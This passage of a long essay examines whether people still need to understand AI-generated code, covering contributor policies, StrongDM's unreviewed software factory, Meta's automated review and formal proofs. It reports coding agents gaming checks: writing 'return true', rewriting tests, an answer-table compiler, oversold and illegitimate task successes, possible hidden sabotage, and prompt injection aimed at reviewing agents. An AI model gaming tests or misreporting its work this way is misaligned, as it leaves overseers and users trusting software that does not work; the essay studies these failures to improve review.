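Rerunning the experiment would not expose a bug in its code, because the same code would make the same mistake. Researchers are also more likely to look for a bug when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them, so errors that make a method look better than it is tend to survive. An error that makes a promising method look worse can lead researchers to abandon it, especially if few people expected it to work.

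These problems affect all research, but the argument treats safety research as the most serious case because its errors may be discovered late. Customers will complain if a shop charges them twice. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. A model trying to undermine the research could also hide sabotage in the same gaps between a specification and its code.

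The argument's conclusion is fairly modest. The conclusion is that understanding the code is necessary for now but not sufficient, since a trained model's behaviour cannot be worked out by reading the program that trained it, and that experts should concentrate on the most important code. This requires less than end-to-end understanding of a large commercial system. The evidence is also one-sided. It consists of the SpecBench and Transluce findings about failed hidden tests and oversold work, and a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were found on review to be illegitimate. These findings are good evidence that automatic checks miss errors, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of those errors a person reading the code would have caught.

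### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted here states the whole case in one place. Put together from Naur, Storey, Osmani and the safety argument, it runs as follows:

1. No specification of ordinary software states every requirement. (Empirical)
2. Whoever writes the code, person or model, fills the gaps, and some of those choices will be wrong for the people who use the software. (Empirical)
3. An automatic check can detect only a departure from a requirement that someone has stated. (Conceptual)
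4. Some wrong choices will therefore pass every automatic check, and finding them takes judgement about what the software is for. (Follows from 1 to 3)
5. Many of these errors depend on code, data or working practices outside the change, so the judgement requires knowing how the parts fit together. (Empirical)
6. Documents cannot hold all of that knowledge. (Partly philosophical, partly empirical)
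7. People who have the knowledge use it in review to find errors that tests and AI reviewers miss. (Empirical)
8. Those errors cost more than it costs to keep people who understand the system. (Empirical, with different answers for different software)

Teams therefore need people with end-to-end understanding, and those people should review generated changes.

The claims about specifications and tests are hard to dispute. The weakest step in the argument is the claim about what people do in review, which Storey and Osmani largely assume. A tired reviewer who knows the nightly job exists may not think of it while reading twelve lines about retries. An AI reviewer with access to every repository might find the job by searching.

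### Rules for contributors

Several open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from strangers, have turned this view into rules. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read all generated code before asking anyone else to. Under its policy, the contributor is always the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions during review. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell people not to submit anything they cannot understand and defend. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a human to sign the legal statement that accompanies each change.

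The rules differ in how much understanding they call for. Asterisk's *AI Policy*, for a telephone software project, expects authors to understand every detail of a change and be able to debug it themselves. Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* asks authors to understand the core ideas "end-to-end" and point out what they are unsure of, and it rules out "The AI did it" as an answer to a reviewer's question. All of these rules place the first duty to understand on the person submitting the change. In effect, they are an attempt to restore the test of understanding that writing code by hand used to provide.

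They also protect reviewers' time. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more of the project's effort than the contribution is worth. It also forbids using AI on the simple tasks it sets aside for beginners, because newcomers are supposed to learn from them. People who maintain an open-source project may have to deal with far more changes than anyone can read. At Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). One account opened twelve in under three hours. DataFusion now limits most contributors to three open pull requests at a time.

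Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, also describes a recent case similar to that of Naur's compiler. Contributors sent patches to the part of DataFusion that handles subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for some new query and introduced several bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and are working on a proper design for the general case. People who knew the system saw that these reasonable-looking fixes were damaging it, as the theory view predicts. Lamb adds that people who write their code by hand also patch symptoms and solve the wrong problem.

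Models may be getting better at accounting for the whole system. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. In the early AI fixes de Icaza saw, models treated symptoms without understanding the system. Over the past year, the fixes have gone from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of one library, but it counts against any version of the argument that depends on agents always missing the design.

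Contributor rules are hard to enforce because a maintainer can't see whether someone understands their own submission. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Contributors had disclosed using AI in 14 percent of them. Maintainers usually gave no reason for flagging or closing a pull request. When they did, the reasons ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked like AI.

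The best-known refusal came in November 2025. Joel Reymont wanted to debug OCaml programs on a Mac and submitted a change of more than 13,000 lines to the language's compiler. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont explained that Claude Code had written most of it and Codex had reviewed it. Reymont had written none of the code but had supervised the work for several days, and claimed to be able to follow and reason about the implementation.

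Some of the files named another developer, Mark Shinwell, as their author. When asked why, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025). Reymont was explaining the names, not the design, so the reply doesn't show that nobody understood the code. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* summarises why the maintainer Gabriel Scherer closed the pull request. The attribution raised copyright questions, nobody had discussed the design beforehand, the project had too few reviewers for a change of that size, somebody would have to maintain the code, and a related project was already working on the same feature.

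None of those reasons is that the code was wrong, and Reymont reported that all the tests passed. The case is better evidence about the effort needed to understand code than about errors. To accept the change, the maintainers would have had to understand 13,000 lines from a contributor who was, by his own account, not a compiler developer. He told people to bring any problems to him, but within the same thread he had moved on to having AI write a new compiler for another language. The *AI Policy* of Icechunk, a data-storage project, addresses this problem by asking contributors to discuss large AI-assisted changes with the maintainers before generating them.

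### Nobody ever understood it all

A big company's software can run to millions of lines, and no engineer there has ever understood all of it. Requiring end-to-end understanding of generated code therefore seems to hold it unfairly to a standard that human-written software never met.

Naur and Storey can reply that they never required one person to understand the whole system. Naur wrote about a theory that a team possesses, and Storey describes fragments of it spread across many people, sometimes thousands. Their view requires only that somebody understands each part and that people know whom to ask. The shop's reviewer needs to know that the finance team handles payments that time out, but not how the nightly job works. Following one payment from the customer's click to the bank is also a far smaller task than understanding everything the shop runs.

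On this reading, the trouble with generated code that everyone has skimmed is that there may be nobody to ask.

The reply creates a problem, though, because Storey's list of places where the theory is held includes documentation, tests, tools and, increasingly, AI agents, as well as people. Naur would have rejected most of that list. If Storey is right, somebody has to explain how much of the theory must remain in human heads, and the proposal that one person should fully understand every generated change is a rule of thumb not backed by an experiment. Naur's remark that dead programs can keep producing useful results also gives the objection some support. A program that rarely changes may need very little understanding for years, though this doesn't apply to the shop's checkout, which someone alters every week.

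### The comparison with compilers

Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, and now hardly anyone reads the instructions a compiler produces. Perhaps people can likewise stop reading source code, and instead write specifications and let a model write the program.

Compilers and models differ mainly in what their output has to match. A programming language's definition specifies what a valid program should do, and the compiler must preserve that behaviour. If it doesn't, the compiler has a bug, and a single repair fixes it for everybody. A request in English comes with no such definition. The shop's specification for cancelled orders does not mention discount vouchers, so a model can either cancel the voucher or give it back and still follow the specification. Osmani similarly argues that two engineers who build from the same specification will produce systems that behave differently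 in many visible ways, and neither will be wrong. Nothing determines what happens to the voucher until the model generates the code, so the shop needs to find out what that code does.

Repeatability matters less than it seems to when people point out, as they often do, that a compiler gives the same output every time and a model may not. Even if a model always returned the same program for the same request, that program would still include a choice about the voucher that nobody was consulted on.

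The contrast with compilers has limits. The definition of the C language leaves the results of some operations open, and compilers have bugs. Some requirements are also exact enough for a machine to check. LLVM's policy lists a change with a proof from Alive2 as an example of a valuable contribution. Alive2 is a tool that checks whether a compiler's rewriting of a program preserves its behaviour. When a team can state what it wants that precisely, the comparison with compilers works well, and reading the code may add little. The voucher example is different because someone first has to decide what the shop wants.

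## The case for checking behaviour and leaving code unread

A shop can find out what its software does with a voucher when a customer cancels an order without reading the code. It can decide what should happen, cancel an order and look at the result. Some engineers would base all review on this method. They accept that specifications have gaps and that agents sometimes game their tests, but they think reading code is an unreliable way to find such problems and that the money is better spent running the software under many conditions. A test that counts charges also protects the shop for longer than a reviewer who notices a double charge in one diff, because the test will run on every later change, even after everyone who remembers the problem has left.

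### StrongDM's software factory

In July 2025 StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, set up a three-person team to see how far it could get without writing any code by hand. Justin McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid people to write or review the code. People supply specifications and descriptions of how customers will use the product. Coding agents then write the program, run it, and revise it until it works well enough.

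The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which gives a yes whatever the input. In an access-control program, that would pass a test that an authorised employee can open a file, but it would also let everyone else open it. McCarthy adds that an agent can rewrite a test stored alongside the code.

The team therefore moved to what it calls "scenarios", stories about a user's whole task. For example, a new employee asks for access to a spreadsheet, a manager agrees, and the access ends when the employee leaves. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't study them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to aggressive testing by an outside team, which works well but has always been expensive. StrongDM uses the scenarios to decide when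 a program is finished, whereas Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests to measure how far agents' programs fell short.

Much of StrongDM's software contains language models of its own, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. Instead of a pass or a fail, the team calculates a satisfaction score, with a language model as the judge:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

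The team wanted to run thousands of scenarios an hour, which outside services would not allow, and to test failures that would be dangerous on a live service. So it had agents build working copies of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, a service companies use to manage employees' logins. According to Willison, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, tested them with the popular code libraries that programs use to connect to the real services, and aimed for complete compatibility.

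The copies would help the shop more than any other part of the method. A copy of the payment company's service could take a payment, send no reply and count the charges, and the agent's retry would fail the test at once.

Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, so the method can produce software that runs. But McCarthy gives no defect rate and no comparison with a team that reviews its code. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

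Delinea's *Why We're Acquiring StrongDM* (2026) announced the purchase in January, before McCarthy described the factory in public, and Delinea had completed it by mid-March. That month Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a product for "AI Software Factories". It blocks an agent from taking a high-consequence step, such as installing a new version for customers, until a person approves it with a key. Delinea, which now owns the best-known unread codebase, is therefore selling other companies a way to require human approval. The key proves who approved the release, but not that they understood it. Neither announcement mentions whether StrongDM's own engineers still follow the two rules.

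### A two-person team with 931 merges

More recent figures come from *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026). The two-person team builds Twill, a marketplace whose members earn money by recommending people they know for jobs (Cate, *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*, 2026). The team's merged pull requests rose from 31 in April 2026 to 931 in November, when they averaged about 31 a day. Two people could hardly read that much code closely, and they consistently spend more on running tests than on AI.

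Their most useful rule guards against tests that pass whether or not the code works. For each bug fix, the agent must break its own fix, show that a named test now fails, and then restore the fix. In the shop, an agent that claimed to have fixed the double charge would have to bring it back temporarily and show a test catching it. This would expose the "return true" shortcut, because a worthless test would still pass after the code was broken. The team also runs dozens of special checks, each prompted by a bug or a near miss.

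People still take part. An owner approves every database change. Before a release, someone accepts the visual differences and looks at how many stored records an update will alter. After the release, someone signs in and clicks through the product.

In November the team made four hotfixes (urgent repairs to the live product), and only one was for a defect. That is a very good record for 931 merges, although it includes only the defects that somebody noticed and thought urgent. The record was worse in August, when Twill launched its platform and seven of its eight hotfixes were for defects. Cate says the launch exposed the team's blind spots, because real users did things the checks had not covered.

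### Cherny's steps

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, has published a series of steps for handing more of a team's work to the model. In the later steps, people stop reviewing code and instead improve the specifications and background information that the model works from. At step three, the reviewer asks "what context was the model missing" and how to supply it next time, rather than whether anyone read the code. Cherny puts Anthropic at step three and himself at step four. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani quotes Cherny as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore", because the job is now to write loops, which are programs that prompt the model and work out what to do next. Osmani is sceptical and warns about the cost.

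Cherny sets conditions for each move. The model needs ways to check its own work from end to end, and automated review and restricted environments stay in place throughout. A team should also establish that it can trust its loops before going further.

Suppose the shop discovers the double charges and asks Cherny's question. The answer is that the agent didn't know that a nightly job settles timed-out payments. Someone adds this to the file that every new session loads and writes a test that counts charges. But the question helps only after somebody has noticed the error, and the person who answers it has to know about the nightly job. Cherny's method therefore shifts the need to understand the system from the reviewer to whoever maintains the context, who can pass that understanding on to every later session.

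*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Cherny's team more than doubled its merged pull requests from June to September, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. Wang wrote it with Morgan Westlee Lunt and Osmani, who also warned of comprehension debt. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and uses reverts and incidents to decide how far it can cut human time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also told readers that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code.

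The number of reverts can rise even as the share of merges reverted falls. If the team went from 1,000 merges with 20 reverts to 2,000 merges with a revert rate 40 percent lower, it would make 24 reverts. Models also improved over the summer, so the review process may not explain the whole fall in the share. Still, the share would normally rise if a team merged twice as much unread or half-read code and was losing control of it.

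### A parser its owner does not read

The programmer Aaron Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes a smaller project with stricter conditions. Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations, asks for the user's approval before running any command that doesn't match a pattern the user has already approved. A second program, ShellSyntaxTree, parses each command so that Netclaw can compare it with those patterns. If it parses a command incorrectly, Netclaw may run something the user never approved. Stannard rarely reads ShellSyntaxTree's code, and once left a coding agent working on it unattended for about two and a half days.

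Stannard gives three reasons why this is reasonable. The program has a narrow job, which is to describe a command's structure, not to determine whether the command is safe. When a command is too complex to analyse, the program stops and warns Netclaw. Checking the program is also quick, because Stannard collected thousands of commands from Netclaw's records, with the correct structure for each, and the program can process them in under a minute.

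The third reason is the feedback from real use. Stannard also owns Netclaw, so before each release Stannard runs a trial version there and looks for wrongly approved commands and needless questions to the user. Finding and analysing a new batch of failures takes a day or two. The failures then join the collection, and every later version has to handle them as well as the old cases. Over time, the collection resembles the commands Netclaw issues much more closely than anything one person could have written in advance.

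Wrongly approved commands are harder to find than needless questions. A needless question annoys a user, who may complain, but a wrongly approved command just runs, so somebody has to look for it. The collection of PowerShell cases is also weaker because Stannard adapted it from cases for the other command language, so it could be missing mistakes that only PowerShell users would run into.

Stannard doesn't recommend the method for most software and says that people should read most of the code that models write for them. Programs for end users have private data, passwords and connections to other systems, all of which take a lot of work to check thoroughly. The shop's checkout fails all three of Stannard's tests. Its job is broad, the correct result depends on the finance team's arrangements, and an error may go unnoticed in a customer's bank account for weeks.

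### *The End of Code Review*

Monperrus argues that people rubber-stamp generated code and can't keep up with its volume. Monperrus also argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that human review of routine changes is no longer worth what it costs.

The evidence that agents can do this work comes from other people's measurements. On SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, agents went from solving under 2 percent of the problems to over 70 percent in about two years. Other studies found that models wrote review comments comparable to those of trained people. SWE-bench is less relevant than it looks, because each problem comes with tests that settle whether the repair works, and a reviewer's hardest job is to find errors that no test covers. Matching human comments is also a low bar if, as Monperrus argues from earlier research,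 people mostly comment on style and miss deep faults.

The claim about cost depends on a comparison that Monperrus describes only in words. Human review of a change is worth paying for if

errors only a person would catch × average harm of each > cost of the person's time

Monperrus reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and that a change often waits more than a day for comments. The paper has no figures for the errors that review catches or the harm they would cause, yet it concludes that the burden of review already outweighs the benefit. To test that conclusion, someone would have to ask people to review a sample of changes that agents had already approved, count the real errors they found, and estimate the harm those errors would have caused.

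Monperrus answers several objections. One is that reviewers protect the overall design. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate design reviews do this better than comments on single changes. This is plausible, since the reviewers at Microsoft rarely raised high-level problems. Another objection is that an attacker could hide instructions in a change to make the reviewing agent approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers were never exposed to it.

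In the conclusion, Monperrus makes the most important concession, leaving to people any change that must meet requirements the agents cannot access. The payment retry is such a change, because the nightly job is in a repository the agent never opened. But the change is twelve lines long and looks routine, and nothing in it indicates that a person should take over. If many ordinary changes are like this, the exception is much larger than Monperrus suggests. Someone would also have to recognise these changes without already knowing what the agents are missing.

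### Errors that the checks cannot detect

All these methods rely on repeating a cycle until the results are good. The agent writes code, the checks find faults, and the agent repairs them. This removes only the errors that the checks detect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 errors and the checks can detect 80. Once the agent has repaired those 80, every check passes, but 20 errors remain. If one repair in ten also introduced an error that the checks cannot detect, there are now 28. The team's records show detected errors falling steadily to zero, even though the number of hidden errors has grown by 40 percent.

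Optimisation can make this worse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs start aiming at it. An agent trying to raise a score will keep any change that raises it, including one that exploits a weakness in the scoring. This is why the compiler in SpecBench that consisted of a table of answers was kept. Zhao and colleagues also found that longer automated searches generally did not close the gap between visible and hidden tests.

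Hidden scenarios are a good reply, but they work best if the team uses them sparingly. Each failure reported to an agent reveals a little about the scenario, so after enough attempts the agent has information about much of what was hidden. McCarthy doesn't say how much a failure reveals to StrongDM's agents. A team can protect against this by keeping one set of scenarios for guiding the agents and another only for measurement, and by writing new ones regularly.

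An average score can also hide rare failures. If the shop simulates 10,000 checkouts in realistic proportions, 20 of them will involve a payment that went through but whose reply got lost. Even if the judge detects every double charge, satisfaction is 9,980 ÷ 10,000, or 99.8 percent, which most teams would accept. At the shop's real volume, that means 200 customers charged twice each day. If the judge checks only the shop's own screens, all 10,000 orders appear to be paid correctly and the score is 100 percent. The shop needs a rule that no order may be charged twice, along with a record of the money that moved. Neither requires anyone to read the code, but somebody has to realise they are needed.

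### One model in every role

In StrongDM's factory, models write the program and the copies of outside services, and a model also judges the results. If a model is wrong about how the payment company handles a repeated charge, it may make the same mistake in the checkout program and in the copy. The two will then work together, and the program will fail only when it connects to the real company's service. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes the same point about the judge, arguing that testing is useful largely because the tester's assumptions differ from the author's. Taylor's use of existing client libraries helps because they provide evidence from outside the factory.

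Monperrus recommends using reviewers based on different models, and one developer's records give some idea of how much this helps. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) looked at 51 occasions when a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. On 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude later agreed was real. In one case, the program counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

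The numbers are rough, as paddo admits. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 occasions, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. A second review by the same model might also have found some of these bugs, and paddo didn't run that comparison on these changes. But separate tests suggest that each model has its own blind spots. In one, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time.

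Using different models helps when one misses something that another would catch, but it helps much less when they all lack the same fact. If models from three companies review the twelve-line retry without access to the repository that contains the nightly job, none of them will flag that job.

More rounds of review are not always better. One Claude Code pull request went through over 50 rounds overnight. According to paddo, the reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

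### Limiting the harm

Supporters also reply that checks needn't be perfect if mistakes do little damage. An agent can't leak customers' card details it can't read or destroy a database it can't change. For similar reasons, Stannard's program leaves decisions about complex commands to the user. Wang explains that the Claude Code team releases new features first to Anthropic's employees and then to the public in stages. Each feature's author and the engineer on duty watch for trouble and can switch the feature off quickly.

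If the shop released the retry gradually, starting with 1 percent of customers, two people a day would pay twice instead of 200. But the usual alarms would not go off, because every affected order appears as paid, and after a week without alarms the shop might release the change to everyone. A daily comparison between the shop's orders and the payment company's records would reveal the problem on the first day. This comparison checks behaviour, as this view recommends, and someone who understood the payment system could design it without ever opening the agent's code.

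### Who is answerable for unread code

Stanford Law School's essay raises a different objection, that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. If StrongDM's product lets an intruder in because of code nobody read, the customer may blame the three engineers, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. The essay adds that customers cannot judge an honest answer about how the software was made, because no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. The contracts still contain the disclaimers that software companies used when people wrote and reviewed every line.

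The gap in liability is probably smaller than the essay suggests. Companies already sell products containing libraries that none of their employees have read, and they cannot avoid every claim by admitting this. Disclosure is a harder problem. The essay describes hypothetical sellers who offer a warranty based on test results instead of human inspection. According to the essay, nobody has yet offered one, partly because insurers have no category for the risk.

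Teams can at least name a responsible person. The Claude Code team's principle is "You land it, you own it" (landing a change means merging it), and paddo reports that the team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Elsewhere the practice is loosening. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approving a change as "still a human call". *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, which can approve changes under a policy the customer's team sets. If a team uses it this way, the person responsible for a faulty change may be whoever wrote the policy, perhaps months earlier and without ever seeing the change.

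## The case for reading only where the risk is high

A policy that lets an AI reviewer approve changes also has to specify which changes a person must still read. Many engineers consider this the most important decision. They think people can read only a small part of the code agents now write, and should read the parts where an error would do the most harm. Tests and AI reviewers would have to be enough for the rest.

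### More code for the same readers

Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from the amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). For the second quarter, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the typical engineer's increase at eight times. A jump from eight to 45 in three months suggests that the two multiples measure different things, but even eight times as much code is far more than the same engineers can read as carefully as before.

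*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a change merged by a person grew by 105.9 percent in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen.

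*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines how code review changed in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased their output by a median of 183 percent. Reviewers still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But on pull requests that did show signs of it, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the early-2024 rate. Multiplying the two changes (2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.02) suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with a pooled rate, and because comment counts miss careful reading that produces no comments. Still, it fits the idea that the amount of human attention available for review has hardly changed.

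The most alarming figures come from telemetry that the vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers, cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026). As teams used more AI, median review time rose by 441.5 percent and merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani points out that Faros sells products in this market. In the public GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues studied, unreviewed merges of agents' code became rarer, so the Faros trend may not hold outside its customers.

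Approval records don't reliably show how much people read. At the financial-technology startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), reviewers gave a median of 6.5 approvals per day of reviewing. One engineer explained that, for one approval, an agent had read the code and the engineer had checked the agent's findings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

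### What 10,000 lines a day would take

*A practical guide to risk-based code review*, an article by the vendor Cortex, cites a SmartBear study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or more than about 500 lines an hour. The study predates coding agents, and generated code may well take longer to check.

Suppose the online shop has ten developers, whose agents change 10,000 lines a day:

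10,000 lines ÷ 500 lines per hour = 20 hours

10,000 lines ÷ 400 lines per sitting = 25 sittings

Each developer would read for two hours a day, a quarter of the working day. That is more than the 10 to 15 percent that Monperrus reports for large organisations, but a determined team could do it. If output then tripled, as it may have at Meta, each developer would read for six hours and have little time for anything else.

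Those hours cover only reading the changed lines. A full check like the one on the payment retry could take an hour for twelve lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take about 833 hours, or 83 hours per developer per day. The team could instead read 1,000 well-chosen lines in two hours and use the other 18 hours for 18 investigations as thorough as the one that uncovered the nightly job. Supporters of the middle view would choose this, provided the team can tell which changes need that scrutiny.

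### Sorting changes by risk

An hour of review is worth more when an error is likely, when reading would probably find it, and when it would do a lot of harm:

value per hour = chance of an error × chance that reading finds it × harm ÷ hours of reading

In a hypothetical shop, a help-page change takes six minutes to read and has a 10 percent chance of containing an error that would cost the shop €100. A payment change takes an hour to read and has a 5 percent chance of containing an error that would cost €20,000. If a reader finds half of these errors, an hour spent on help pages saves €50 on average and an hour spent on payments saves €500. Reading the payment change is the better use of time, even though it is less likely to contain an error.

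Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely for every change, so teams use rougher signs. One is the possible damage, which Osmani calls the "blast radius". Another is whether the effects can be undone. The shop can restore an old page layout in minutes, but it can't recall parcels already on their way, and deleted addresses may be gone for good. A third sign is exposure to attackers, which makes a rare error more likely to do harm. An attacker will look for the strange input that breaks the login page, even if an ordinary customer may never type it. Novelty also matters, since a team that has made the same kind of change many times knows how it usually fails.

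Osmani (2026), *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, requires two checks before the most dangerous code is merged. A person must work through what an attacker might try, and a security tool must scan the code. This rule covers any change that touches logins, payments, secrets such as passwords and keys, or untrusted input, meaning anything an outsider can send to the program. The principle in Osmani's later essay is "Tier by risk, not by author." For payment code, it adds two AI reviewers and a person who owns the system, while a small configuration change gets an automatic check and a glance.

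Reviewers seem to do both. For Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners, apparently the same ones who answered the questions about evidence in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, rated how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its tests without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
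| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk tidying | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Almost no one would approve security-sensitive code without scrutiny, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Who wrote the code mattered most for restructuring, where a change looks harmless if the reviewer believes the claim that it affects nothing else. The researchers treat the differences between answers about human and AI code as upper limits, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation.

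Respondents also sorted changes before reading them. Almost two thirds were more likely to postpone an AI-written change with a vague generated description, and about half would postpone a very large one or one that altered behaviour without tests. Some wanted a rule that changes to logins, permissions or secrets go to whoever owns that area. In the shop, a similar rule for payments would send the retry to someone likely to know about the nightly job.

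Meta has automated much of the sorting with a system called RADAR, which can merge an agent's change without any human review. The change must come from an approved source and avoid excluded areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A statistical model must also rank it among the least risky changes, usually the safest 20 percent, or 50 percent for types of task with a good safety record. An AI reviewer then reads the code and sends it to a person if it finds any sign of risk. Even after approval, a delay gives people time to stop the merge.

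RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by the time of the paper. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues say this comparison is not causal, and RADAR selects changes that already look safe. The low rates are good evidence that the sorting works, but they can't show what human reviewers would have caught. Meta's AI reviewer also treats restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged as a sign of safety, so it has to verify that the behaviour is unchanged, a claim practitioners are reluctant to accept from an AI author.

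In an example setting from the paper, the risk model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that would cause incidents. If ten of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes contain six of them and the other 900 contain four. A flagged change is therefore about 13 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so reading it is a much better use of a reader's time. But if people read only the flagged changes, they miss four of the ten harmful changes even if they catch every error in what they read.

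### Reading something shorter than the code

People can also save attention by reading a short statement of what the code should do and leaving a computer to check the code against it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a range of such statements, from ordinary tests to logical conditions that a program can prove. They differ in how much they establish:

| What people read | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
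| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification in prose | What the team wants | Whether the code does it |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results in these cases | Every other case |
| Assertions about results | The program detects a violation when one occurs | Conditions nobody stated, and cases that have not yet occurred |
| Statement of a machine-checked theorem | The code satisfies the statement for every input the theorem covers | Whether the statement says what the team wants, and whether its assumptions are true |

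Tests are the easiest of these to read, but threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* warns that anyone who reads only the tests has to trust that the agent covered the edge cases and every side effect. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) adds that code and tests from the same model session may share a mistaken assumption, as they did in the payment retry.

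An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs. The shop's assertion might be that the total charged for an order never exceeds the order's price. That one line covers every order, including combinations no tester thought of, and a product manager could judge whether it is right. Experiments would be needed to show whether people judge assertions better than code. The check has to use the payment company's records, because the checkout program's own records look correct after a double charge.

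A proof covers cases that have not happened yet. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes thousands of lines of code along with a formal proof, which a small trusted program then checks. People would read a 25-line specification instead of the code or the proof. That is one two-hundredth of the 5,000 lines in the paper's example of a review, although each line would need far more thought.

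The difficulty is choosing the 25 lines. Suppose the shop's specification for refunds is:

for every order, 0 ≤ amount refunded ≤ amount paid

A function that never refunds anything satisfies this specification, and a proof checker will confirm that it does. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes the same problem in generated C programs, where a tool may verify code against a specification too weak to express the requirement. The shop can add a rule that a customer who cancels before dispatch gets a full refund, but the specification still omits vouchers.

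*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) is the most detailed report on agents writing proved code. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, along with nearly all the specifications. The checking tool split the proofs into 49,280 small claims, such as that a calculation never overflows, and established every one. For one encryption component, Philipp spent about six hours on supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. The ratio is roughly 40 to 1, or 20 to 1 counting the effort of preparing the agents' instructions and reviewing. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

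For most of the components, the proofs showed only that the program would not crash or misuse memory, not that it computed the right thing. In that encryption component, the agent packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, but published test values for the larger versions exposed the error. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields while calculating the encryption keys. All the proofs succeeded again, because nobody had stated the correct order of the fields as a property to prove. The opening exchange with another computer also appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people.

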